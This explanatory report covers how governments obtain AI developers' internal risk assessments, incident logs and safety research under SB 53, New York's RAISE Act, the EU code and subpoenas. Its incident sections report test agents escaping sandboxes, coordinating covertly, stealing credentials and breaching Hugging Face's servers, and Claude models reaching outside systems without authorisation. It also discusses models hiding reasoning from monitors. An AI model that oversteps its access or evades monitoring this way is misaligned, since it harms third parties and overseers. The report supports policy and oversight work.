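# How AI developers are made to give internal risk assessments and safety research to governments

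## The documents at issue and the ways they reach a government

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, study the dangers of their own models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Their staff test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They also write internal risk assessments, which give the company's own judgement of what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards work, and keep incident records of times a model caused harm or nearly did. The companies publish some of this work but keep most of it private. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to hand over some of the unpublished material, and in 2026 American officials began demanding more from individual companies, especially OpenAI.

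Officials depend for information on the company they are trying to supervise, which knows the most about what its model can do and has the most to lose by describing it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give several reasons for a developer to stay quiet. A competitor could infer its research strategy from how it divides its computing power. An attacker could use a description of its safeguards to get around them. News that a model works with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention. They think that short public summaries and confidential channels deal with most of these worries, but concede that no channel removes the risk that a regulator will object to what the developer discloses.

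In July 2026 OpenAI published a post explaining that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later the state of Alabama served OpenAI with a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce documents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) takes the wording of three of its 16 requests from that post.

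### What the companies hold

Capability test results record what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial Anthropic ran before announcing its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested how far the model could help people with virology protocols, using a version without the usual safety filters. It compared that version's users with people who had an earlier Claude model and people who had no AI help.

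In a risk report on internal use, a company argues that its own staff can safely work with a model, including one that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August and published with redactions, is the fullest example. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) presents numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then describes the limits of the argument and how Anthropic monitors internal use. Such a report can include disclosures that reflect badly on the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters against biological weapons work had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human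 feedback platforms, to which roughly 50,000 people had access in that time.

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard form for these reports. The form covers two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals a model, and describes the means, motive and opportunity for each. They would put the material on employees in a confidential annex because publishing the defences would also help a malicious insider.

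Incident logs record what a model did. For an AI agent, they are mainly transcripts of the instructions it received, the commands it ran and the replies it got back. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a search of such transcripts. Staff found three occasions on which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

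Staff objections are the emails, chat messages and memos in which employees warn that a test is unsafe or a conclusion is too reassuring. Alabama also ordered OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce all documents about those concerns. The answer would identify the best witnesses for investigators, but it would also reveal their names to anyone else who read it, at a tense time for safety staff. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had fired three safety employees over the alleged sharing of confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been its contact with those evaluators for reviews of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. Constantin's *OpenAI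 whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

Unpublished studies make up the last and loosest group. Some are formal experiments, and others are surveys or monitoring exercises that a company runs for its own use. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the unpublished material that Anthropic showed METR to support an earlier risk report, from February 2026. The material included some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the questions from a staff survey on how employees used the models. Anthropic had cited the survey's results in the report.

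These documents differ from the safety frameworks and system cards that developers routinely publish. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. It need not contain findings about any particular model. A system card contains such findings and describes the model's tests and safeguards, usually on the day the company releases the model. The Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025) summarises a December 2025 letter in which four US senators described system cards as the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI. The comparison is slightly generous, because a developer largely chooses what goes in its system card, while a food company does not choose what goes on its label.

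A government that waited for system cards would also learn about some models late and might never learn about others. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The August risk report covered a model called only "Model 2", which Anthropic has no plans to release.

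### Three routes to a government

A law can create a standing duty, which requires a company to file information on a schedule or at a set stage without being asked. It can create a triggered duty, which requires the company to report when a defined event happens. An official can also make a demand, which is a request or order for documents addressed to a named company.

| Route | Who starts it | What the company produces | Whether the public sees it | What follows a refusal |
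|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing duty | The legislature, by fixing the schedule or stage | A policy, a summary or a full report | Safety frameworks, yes, with redactions; assessments of internal use, usually not | A fine or civil penalty |
| Triggered duty | The company, once it recognises the event | An incident report, due within hours or days | Usually not | A fine or civil penalty, if the authority learns of the event |
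| Demand by letter | A legislator or other official | Written answers and whatever documents the company chooses to add | Often the letter; the answers only if one side releases them | No legal penalty, though a subpoena may follow |
| Demand by subpoena | An agency or a legislative committee | The records described, with a list of those withheld | Usually not, unless the matter reaches a court or a hearing | The issuer can ask a court to enforce the order |

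Standing duties have the widest reach, because they cover every developer above a legal threshold and apply before anything has gone wrong. Under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, large developers must send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general AI models specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a summary that contains little information.

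A duty triggered by an event produces more specific information on a short deadline. SB 53, for instance, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But the deadline helps only if the company notices the event. According to several state attorneys general, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible in the Hugging Face case only after the victim had gone to the FBI.

When an official demands information, the official chooses the questions. Demands vary greatly in force. On 4 August 2026 a coalition of states sent OpenAI a letter about the breach, telling it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a letter carries no penalty of its own, and neither does one from a single senator. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc,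 2026) describes the 16 questions that Josh Hawley sent OpenAI in September. Alabama, a member of the coalition, followed the states' letter with its subpoena on 20 August, setting a deadline of 14 September.

Even an enforceable order can produce less than the issuer wanted. Four days after Alabama's deadline, Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* that the attorney general's chief counsel had complained that OpenAI had not turned over everything the state sought. A company can also dispute an order's legal basis. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama consumers, although the state was investigating under its consumer-protection law.

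Another limit of demands is that investigators can be precise only about what they already partly know. The most precise requests in the Alabama subpoena quote OpenAI's post or a Reuters article. One seeks material on models that had left notes for future versions of themselves, a detail that came from Reuters. For anything that had not yet come to light, the state's lawyers had to use broad language about "any other incidents". A demand therefore works best when a filing, a leak or a news report has come first.

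### Summaries, finished reports and underlying records

Two governments can "receive the risk assessment" and learn very different amounts. A summary gives the company's conclusion in a page or two. It is useful to a regulator mainly as a commitment, because officials can later hold the company to its written statement that it considers a risk low. They cannot tell from the summary whether the conclusion is sound.

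A finished report also contains the developer's argument, and a competent reader can find a weak step in it without seeing all the data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research, including five passages missing from the public version, and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. One problem was the staff survey, which METR found gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

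The company selects the evidence that goes into a finished report, and a careful argument can rest on an incomplete search. A government can check for this only with the underlying records (transcripts, test scores, survey responses, messages). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. On 30 July 2026, the company announced three test incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Nothing suggests that the July announcement was dishonest, but a regulator who had only that document would have had the wrong number. The company had the wrong number too, and found its mistake because it was preparing to show the transcripts to an outsider.

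Access to records can also change a judgement. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

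One drawback of records is their bulk. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and the company used Claude to review those and found no further case of similar severity. Few regulators could repeat this search, and one that received the transcripts without a report to guide it would struggle to decide where to start. It is probably most practical for regulators to read the report first and then ask for the records behind its most important claims.

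METR got its access by agreement with Anthropic, outside all three legal routes, and Anthropic set the terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions. A government with legal powers would not need to accept such terms, but so far METR, which has no legal powers, has published the closest readings of these documents.

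### What "suppressed research" can mean

People who accuse a company of suppressing research may have any of four things in mind, and each leaves a different trace.

A company may never have started a study, perhaps because someone feared the answer, and so have nothing to hand over. Under Alabama's instructions, a company with no documents that match a request only has to say so. A law that requires developers to run a particular test can close this gap, which a demand for existing documents leaves open.

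In other cases, managers may have stopped a study before it was finished. Plans, partial data and messages about the decision usually survive, but they need careful reading because teams also abandon projects when the money runs out or the method is poor.

Editing is harder to see from outside, because the finished document looks complete. Earlier drafts can show what changed. Alabama's lawyers defined "document" so that every differing version counts separately, and told OpenAI to produce the earlier versions along with the current one. Edits alone prove little. For example, METR made minor changes to its October review after Anthropic commented on it, but reported that none of its conclusions had changed. An investigator comparing drafts would want to know whether a finding about risk was removed or weakened, and who asked for that.

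Finally, a company may finish a study and keep it private, as the tobacco industry did with much of its work on smoking. This kind of study is the easiest to obtain by demand, provided the file still exists. Alabama required OpenAI to name the person responsible for destroying any relevant document and to give the date, manner and reason.

Keeping research private is not in itself unlawful. Companies in every industry hold unpublished studies, and no general rule obliges them to publish. Some have good reasons not to, since a description of how a model got past its safeguards may help an attacker, and a half-finished experiment may mislead. Secrecy becomes a legal problem when somebody has a right to the information. A duty to file documents or report incidents can create that right, as can a company's own public statements, if it has assured customers that a product is safe while holding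 findings that suggest otherwise. Consumer-protection law covers that kind of deception, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as the law that OpenAI may have broken.

A subpoena also creates a right to the documents. Alabama attached an affidavit form to its order to OpenAI. In it, the person who compiled the company's answer must swear that the company withheld nothing except on grounds of legal privilege, chiefly the confidentiality of communications with lawyers. OpenAI could lawfully have kept a study private until 20 August, but must then give it to the state or list it as privileged.

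## Risk reports that developers must file on a schedule

California's SB 53 has imposed ongoing duties on frontier developers since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with nearly the same wording. Developers send longer reports to the European Union's regulator under an EU code of practice.

### Who SB 53 covers, and for which risks

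California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much computing power. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

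Large developers must do most of the paperwork. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each model they release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk, but the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with billions from investors but very little revenue could therefore train a model as powerful as any competitor's without having to give the state a risk assessment.

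"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
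- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form outside AI models, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

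Delaney and colleagues list sabotage of AI research among the main dangers of internal use. They warn that a misbehaving model or a malicious employee could corrupt the data or code that the company uses to train its next model, and that this damage could build up over time and be hard to detect. Because the definition requires a "single incident", a developer could argue that it excludes such slow damage unless the damage leads to one event with the required toll.

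### What a developer publishes and what it sends in confidence

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how it decides that a model could be dangerous, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a cautious legal department has some reason to promise less.

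Each new model also needs a "transparency report" by the day the developer deploys it. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough.

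The statute, though, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access that is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that only the company's own staff use never triggers a transparency report. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the OpenAI agents in the July break-in were copies of an unreleased research model, running with their usual cyber safeguards switched off for the test.

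SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. They must file it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. The law does not specify the summary's length or contents, and developers need not attach the assessment itself.

The word "any" could also be read to mean that a company has nothing to summarise if it made no new assessment during the quarter. The published framework limits this loophole somewhat, because it must describe how the company assesses internal use. A company that stopped these assessments would have to break its own framework or change it publicly.

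The office also has to do much less with these summaries than with incident reports. It must review the incident reports that developers file, and may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish anonymised information about incidents every year. California's law has no matching provisions for the summaries of internal use. The office must receive them and restrict access to staff who need to see them, but the law does not require anyone to evaluate them. It also does not expressly empower the office to order the full assessment behind a summary.

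The main legal check on the content is a rule against misleading statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The rule is not limited to public statements, so it probably covers the confidential summaries too. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An omission might make a summary misleading, but the state would first have to discover the omission.

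A large developer that breaks the rule, fails to file, or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty also applies to a company that fails to send a "compliant" document, but it is hard to say when a very short summary would fail to comply, because the rule doesn't specify what the document must contain.

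### New York's law and the European code

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Underlying legal duties since 2 August 2025 |
| Who files | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers with a model developed, deployed or operating in the state | Developers that have signed the code |
| What they file on internal use | A summary of any assessment | A summary of any assessment | A passage in a full report on each model |
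| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Before the model goes on the EU market, with later updates |
| Detail | Not specified | Not specified, but the office can make rules | Uses, reasons for accepting the risk, security measures |

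The first version of New York's RAISE Act was considerably stronger than the amended law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, describes what the legislature removed. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it. The March 2026 amendment dropped the audit and the release ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

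Cooley describes New York's duty to send summaries of internal-use assessments as matching California's, but the texts differ on who controls the timetable. In California the developer specifies another schedule and tells the state, while under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* the developer requests one and the state's new office must agree. New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Narayan suggests the office could share reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

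New York's most important addition is the power to make rules. The office can consider extra reporting requirements that it decides would help safety and transparency, and could presumably use this power to specify what a summary must contain. Cooley finds no similar power in SB 53. New York developers must also register, identify their main owners and pay a share of the office's running costs, so the regulator's funding does not depend on the state budget alone.

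It is unclear whether either law will last. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Congress was the most likely route to overriding the RAISE Act, and that without Congress the administration could probably do little to block it. Other states have continued to legislate. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

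The EU's approach is more demanding on paper. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. A signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting the model on the EU market. It updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies.

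The code, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, requires these model reports to give a "detailed justification" of why the remaining risks are acceptable. The reports must also describe the security measures in place and how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. European officials should therefore receive reasoning that an expert could test, whereas Californian officials may receive only conclusions.

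The European duty is less certain for models that stay inside a company. The AI Act covers risks from developing and using general-purpose models, but Delaney and colleagues note that it does not expressly say whether this includes internal use. The first report is also due only when a model is about to go on the market, whereas California's quarterly schedule does not depend on a release.

### A quarterly summary for one model

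Delaney and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues propose report contents that the statutes do not specify, but their proposals have no legal force. Applying them to Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a summary could include or omit. Anthropic's staff had the model for internal use from 24 February 2026, during the first quarter in which SB 53 applied. What Anthropic told California about it is confidential.

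Delaney and colleagues would have the company first ask whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. Mythos Preview did; Anthropic considered it so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that it did not plan to sell the model generally. The company would then ask whether its existing safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, still holds. A jump in hacking ability would invalidate any safety case that relied on the model being too weak to do serious harm, and the company would then have 14 days to send a comprehensive new report. Counting from 24 February, the deadline would have been 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model to the public. In this scheme, the quarterly filing is a backstop for periods in which many small changes add up.

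The report would cover the model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. On means, Anthropic would give the model's scores on tests of hacking, software engineering and AI research, and compare them with the scores of public models. It would also describe how much the model was speeding up the company's own research. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. When a company surveys its staff, Delaney and colleagues would want it to report the wording of the questions, how it chose the respondents and how long they took to answer, along with the average. METR's criticism of Anthropic's earlier staff survey shows why those details matter.

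Evidence on motive would include tests in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. It would also include any misbehaviour that staff had seen in ordinary use, with a deliberately low bar for inclusion. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos Preview against its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and was unsure how much this had affected the model's reasoning in general. Monitors read that reasoning to look for bad intentions, and such training can teach a model to leave them out. The accident clearly belongs in a risk report because a regulator would need to know about it to decide how much to trust the monitoring.

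On opportunity, the report would state whether the model can run commands, change code without human review or extend its own access inside the company. It would give the share of known bad behaviours that the monitoring catches and the rate of false alarms. Mythos Preview went through a 24-hour period of alignment testing before wide internal use, and a report should describe such testing and its results. The report should also cover outside tests. Charnock and colleagues describe one in which David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

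A confidential annex on employees would give the approximate number of staff at each level of access and the number who could use versions without safety filters. It would also describe security vetting and any breaches of security rules.

By contrast, a company that followed only the wording of SB 53 might state in its summary that it had assessed catastrophic risk from the internal use of one new model, judged it low, and relied on monitoring and access controls. Even if all of this were true, the state would not learn about the training accident, the monitors' failure rate or the model's freedom to change code. It also would not learn whether the company judged the risk low because the model lacked the ability to cause such harm or because of safeguards that might fail. That difference matters because Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of ability to weaken first as models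 improve.

Their rules for writing a report would prevent some of this. A developer should present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, state its uncertainty, and explain why it left out any recommended type of evidence. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether the developer left the evidence out deliberately or never ran the test. These rules would help a regulator more than a long list of benchmark scores, and New York could adopt them without choosing which benchmarks matter.

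The two papers disagree about which models companies should report on. Delaney and colleagues focus on internal systems that are riskier than the company's public ones. Charnock and colleagues focus on what a model is used for, and include a publicly available model if staff use it to write training code, generate training data or do safety research. They would also have the company report important new uses even if it believes its existing safety case covers them. SB 53's phrase "internal use of its frontier models" is closer to this wider approach because it doesn't exclude models that customers can also buy.

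The standard of comparison is another difficulty. Delaney and colleagues would have a developer argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that from publicly available AI systems. This is sensible for information about weapons, where a secret model matters only if it offers more help than a public one. But as competitors release more dangerous models, a company could keep reporting a small added risk while the total rose. Charnock and colleagues see a related danger, that developers will justify their own governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker.

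### The costs of fuller reports

Charnock and colleagues want a high-level public report alongside the confidential one, so much of their paper covers the possible effects of disclosure. Besides worries about trade secrets, attackers and regulators' reactions, they raise the possibility of a race, in which one company publishes a large shift of computing power towards internal AI research and its competitors might feel compelled to follow. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish rounded or normalised figures, and give exact ones only to regulators or to outside experts under a non-disclosure agreement.

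They also separate two kinds of safety information that companies tend to protect together. Describing how a company trains a model to behave well usually reveals no particular weakness, but an attacker or a misaligned model that reads about the company's monitoring can learn what to avoid. Delaney and colleagues likewise advise companies that are deciding on redactions to consider what their own AI systems might read.

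The benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues recommend are difficult to run reliably, so they suggest new scores after major internal updates or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They expect a company to spend the most at the start, when it has to inventory its internal models, and less after that, because developers already produce much of the material for system cards. They did not estimate how much money or staff time the work would take.

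For companies unwilling to answer every question, the paper recommends four as offering the most benefit for the least risk: what worrying behaviour the company monitors and how it would respond; how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones; what safeguards are in place; and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. The last would be especially useful because officials could track the share from quarter to quarter, and a decline would show that people were handing more of the work to models.

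Charnock and colleagues accept that an outsider may be unable to confirm a report's accuracy. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks are a written record that officials can later check their claims against. That seems optimistic for the quarterly summaries. A written record deters a company only if someone is likely to compare it with the facts, and SB 53 gives the office that receives the summaries little means to do so.

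### What developers have filed so far

California accepts the summaries through an online portal. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the California Office of Emergency Services' website, links to the portal but doesn't list the number of filings, any company names or any examples. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. A developer on the default three-month schedule should have filed about three times by early December 2026, but the public cannot tell from the state's page whether any company has done so, or which companies have chosen a different schedule. The annual report due from 2027 may not help, because it only has to cover incidents.

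The best public evidence of what developers could file is therefore material they release voluntarily, such as Anthropic's risk reports. Charnock and colleagues also mention METR's assessment of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That assessment was the first to compare the risks of internal use across companies, and no statute required it.

New York has received no summaries under its Act because the duty to file them has not begun. The state is still building the office that will read them. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. The office opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce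 RAISE Act* (2026). On the default schedule, developers' first summaries would be due around the end of March 2027.

### The federal government's voluntary review

The federal government imposes no equivalent filing duty. It offers to examine some models before release, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement. *President Trump Signs Executive Order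 Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window and that the White House postponed a planned signing over fears for American competitiveness.

Access to a model has a large advantage over a summary because government experts can test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. But the order concerns cyber abilities and plans for release. It does not require a company to hand over its own risk assessments, and a model the company intends to keep for internal use never has to enter the process.

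The government has also restricted models outside the voluntary process. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Five Democratic senators describe these events in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. Officials later described it as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after private negotiations.

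The senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real security problem, but argued that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may turn to Chinese ones. In their letter, they asked the administration to explain within 30 days its standards for restricting a model, the legal powers it would use and how a company could appeal. They also wanted Congress to pass a law governing the review of frontier models.

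Their complaint was mainly about access to models, but it is also relevant to disclosure. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a worrying test result would want to know what officials might do with it, and in June 2026 it could not have learned this from the order or any published standard. SB 53 is more predictable, since it gives California no power to shut down a company's model, even if the company files an alarming summary.

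## Duties to report incidents, and the incidents they miss

California, New York and the EU also require developers to report certain events soon after they happen. A quarterly summary can be three months out of date by the time an official reads it, and the government needs to know sooner than that if a model has broken into someone's network.

A duty to report incidents has five parts: a defined event, a deadline, a starting point for the deadline, a recipient and a list of required contents. The definition matters most, because a company does not have to report an event that falls outside it, however alarming. The starting point matters too. In California, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the event, so a company that notices late can still report on time.

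### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53's 15-day deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident". The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
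- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

The developer sends the report to the Office of Emergency Services. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to attach logs. Members of the public, including victims, can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

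If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a developer in California must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, and loss of control does not count as one until somebody has been hurt. So if a model had escaped and was about to injure someone for the first time, the 24-hour limit would probably apply only if the model had also deceived its developer.

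### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which AI agents must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers whose only intended link to the outside was an internal service for installing software.

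Most of the agents responsible for the breach ran on the unreleased research model, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers. Agents that were stuck on their tasks used the software service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they began looking for the test's answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents.

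According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but that it still had to find a solution. The break-in did not improve the agents' test scores.

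Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

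OpenAI discovered the connection because its agents had also broken into part of its own network, which set off an alert on 19 July. Investigators found some Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and it told the public on 21 July.

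The first public account, from OpenAI (2026), was incomplete. It called the research model "pre-release", and OpenAI added a week later that it had never intended to release the model. The post also omitted several earlier warnings, which the August report disclosed. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software service, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

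SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, and this timeline has more than one possible discovery date. If the law covered the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could count the 15 days from 20 July, and its public statement came well within them. But a state lawyer might treat the agents' earlier attack on OpenAI's own software service as a separate incident, which the company discovered on 5 July or even 27 June. A filing based on OpenAI's July post could also have met the law's short list of required contents without telling the state about the warnings in May and June. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but does not require it to.

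### Whether SB 53 required a report

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the breach because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason holds for most of the law's definition of an incident, but neither reason fits the provision on deception very well.

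OpenAI's accounts describe no theft of model weights, so the provision on weights does not apply. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but the statute covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the accounts describe no injuries.

The provision on catastrophic risk comes a little closer to applying. It covers unsupervised cyberattacks, among other conduct, and the statute's definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen code could count. But the damage would have to exceed $1 billion, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a loss on that scale.

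The legislature chose these limits. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

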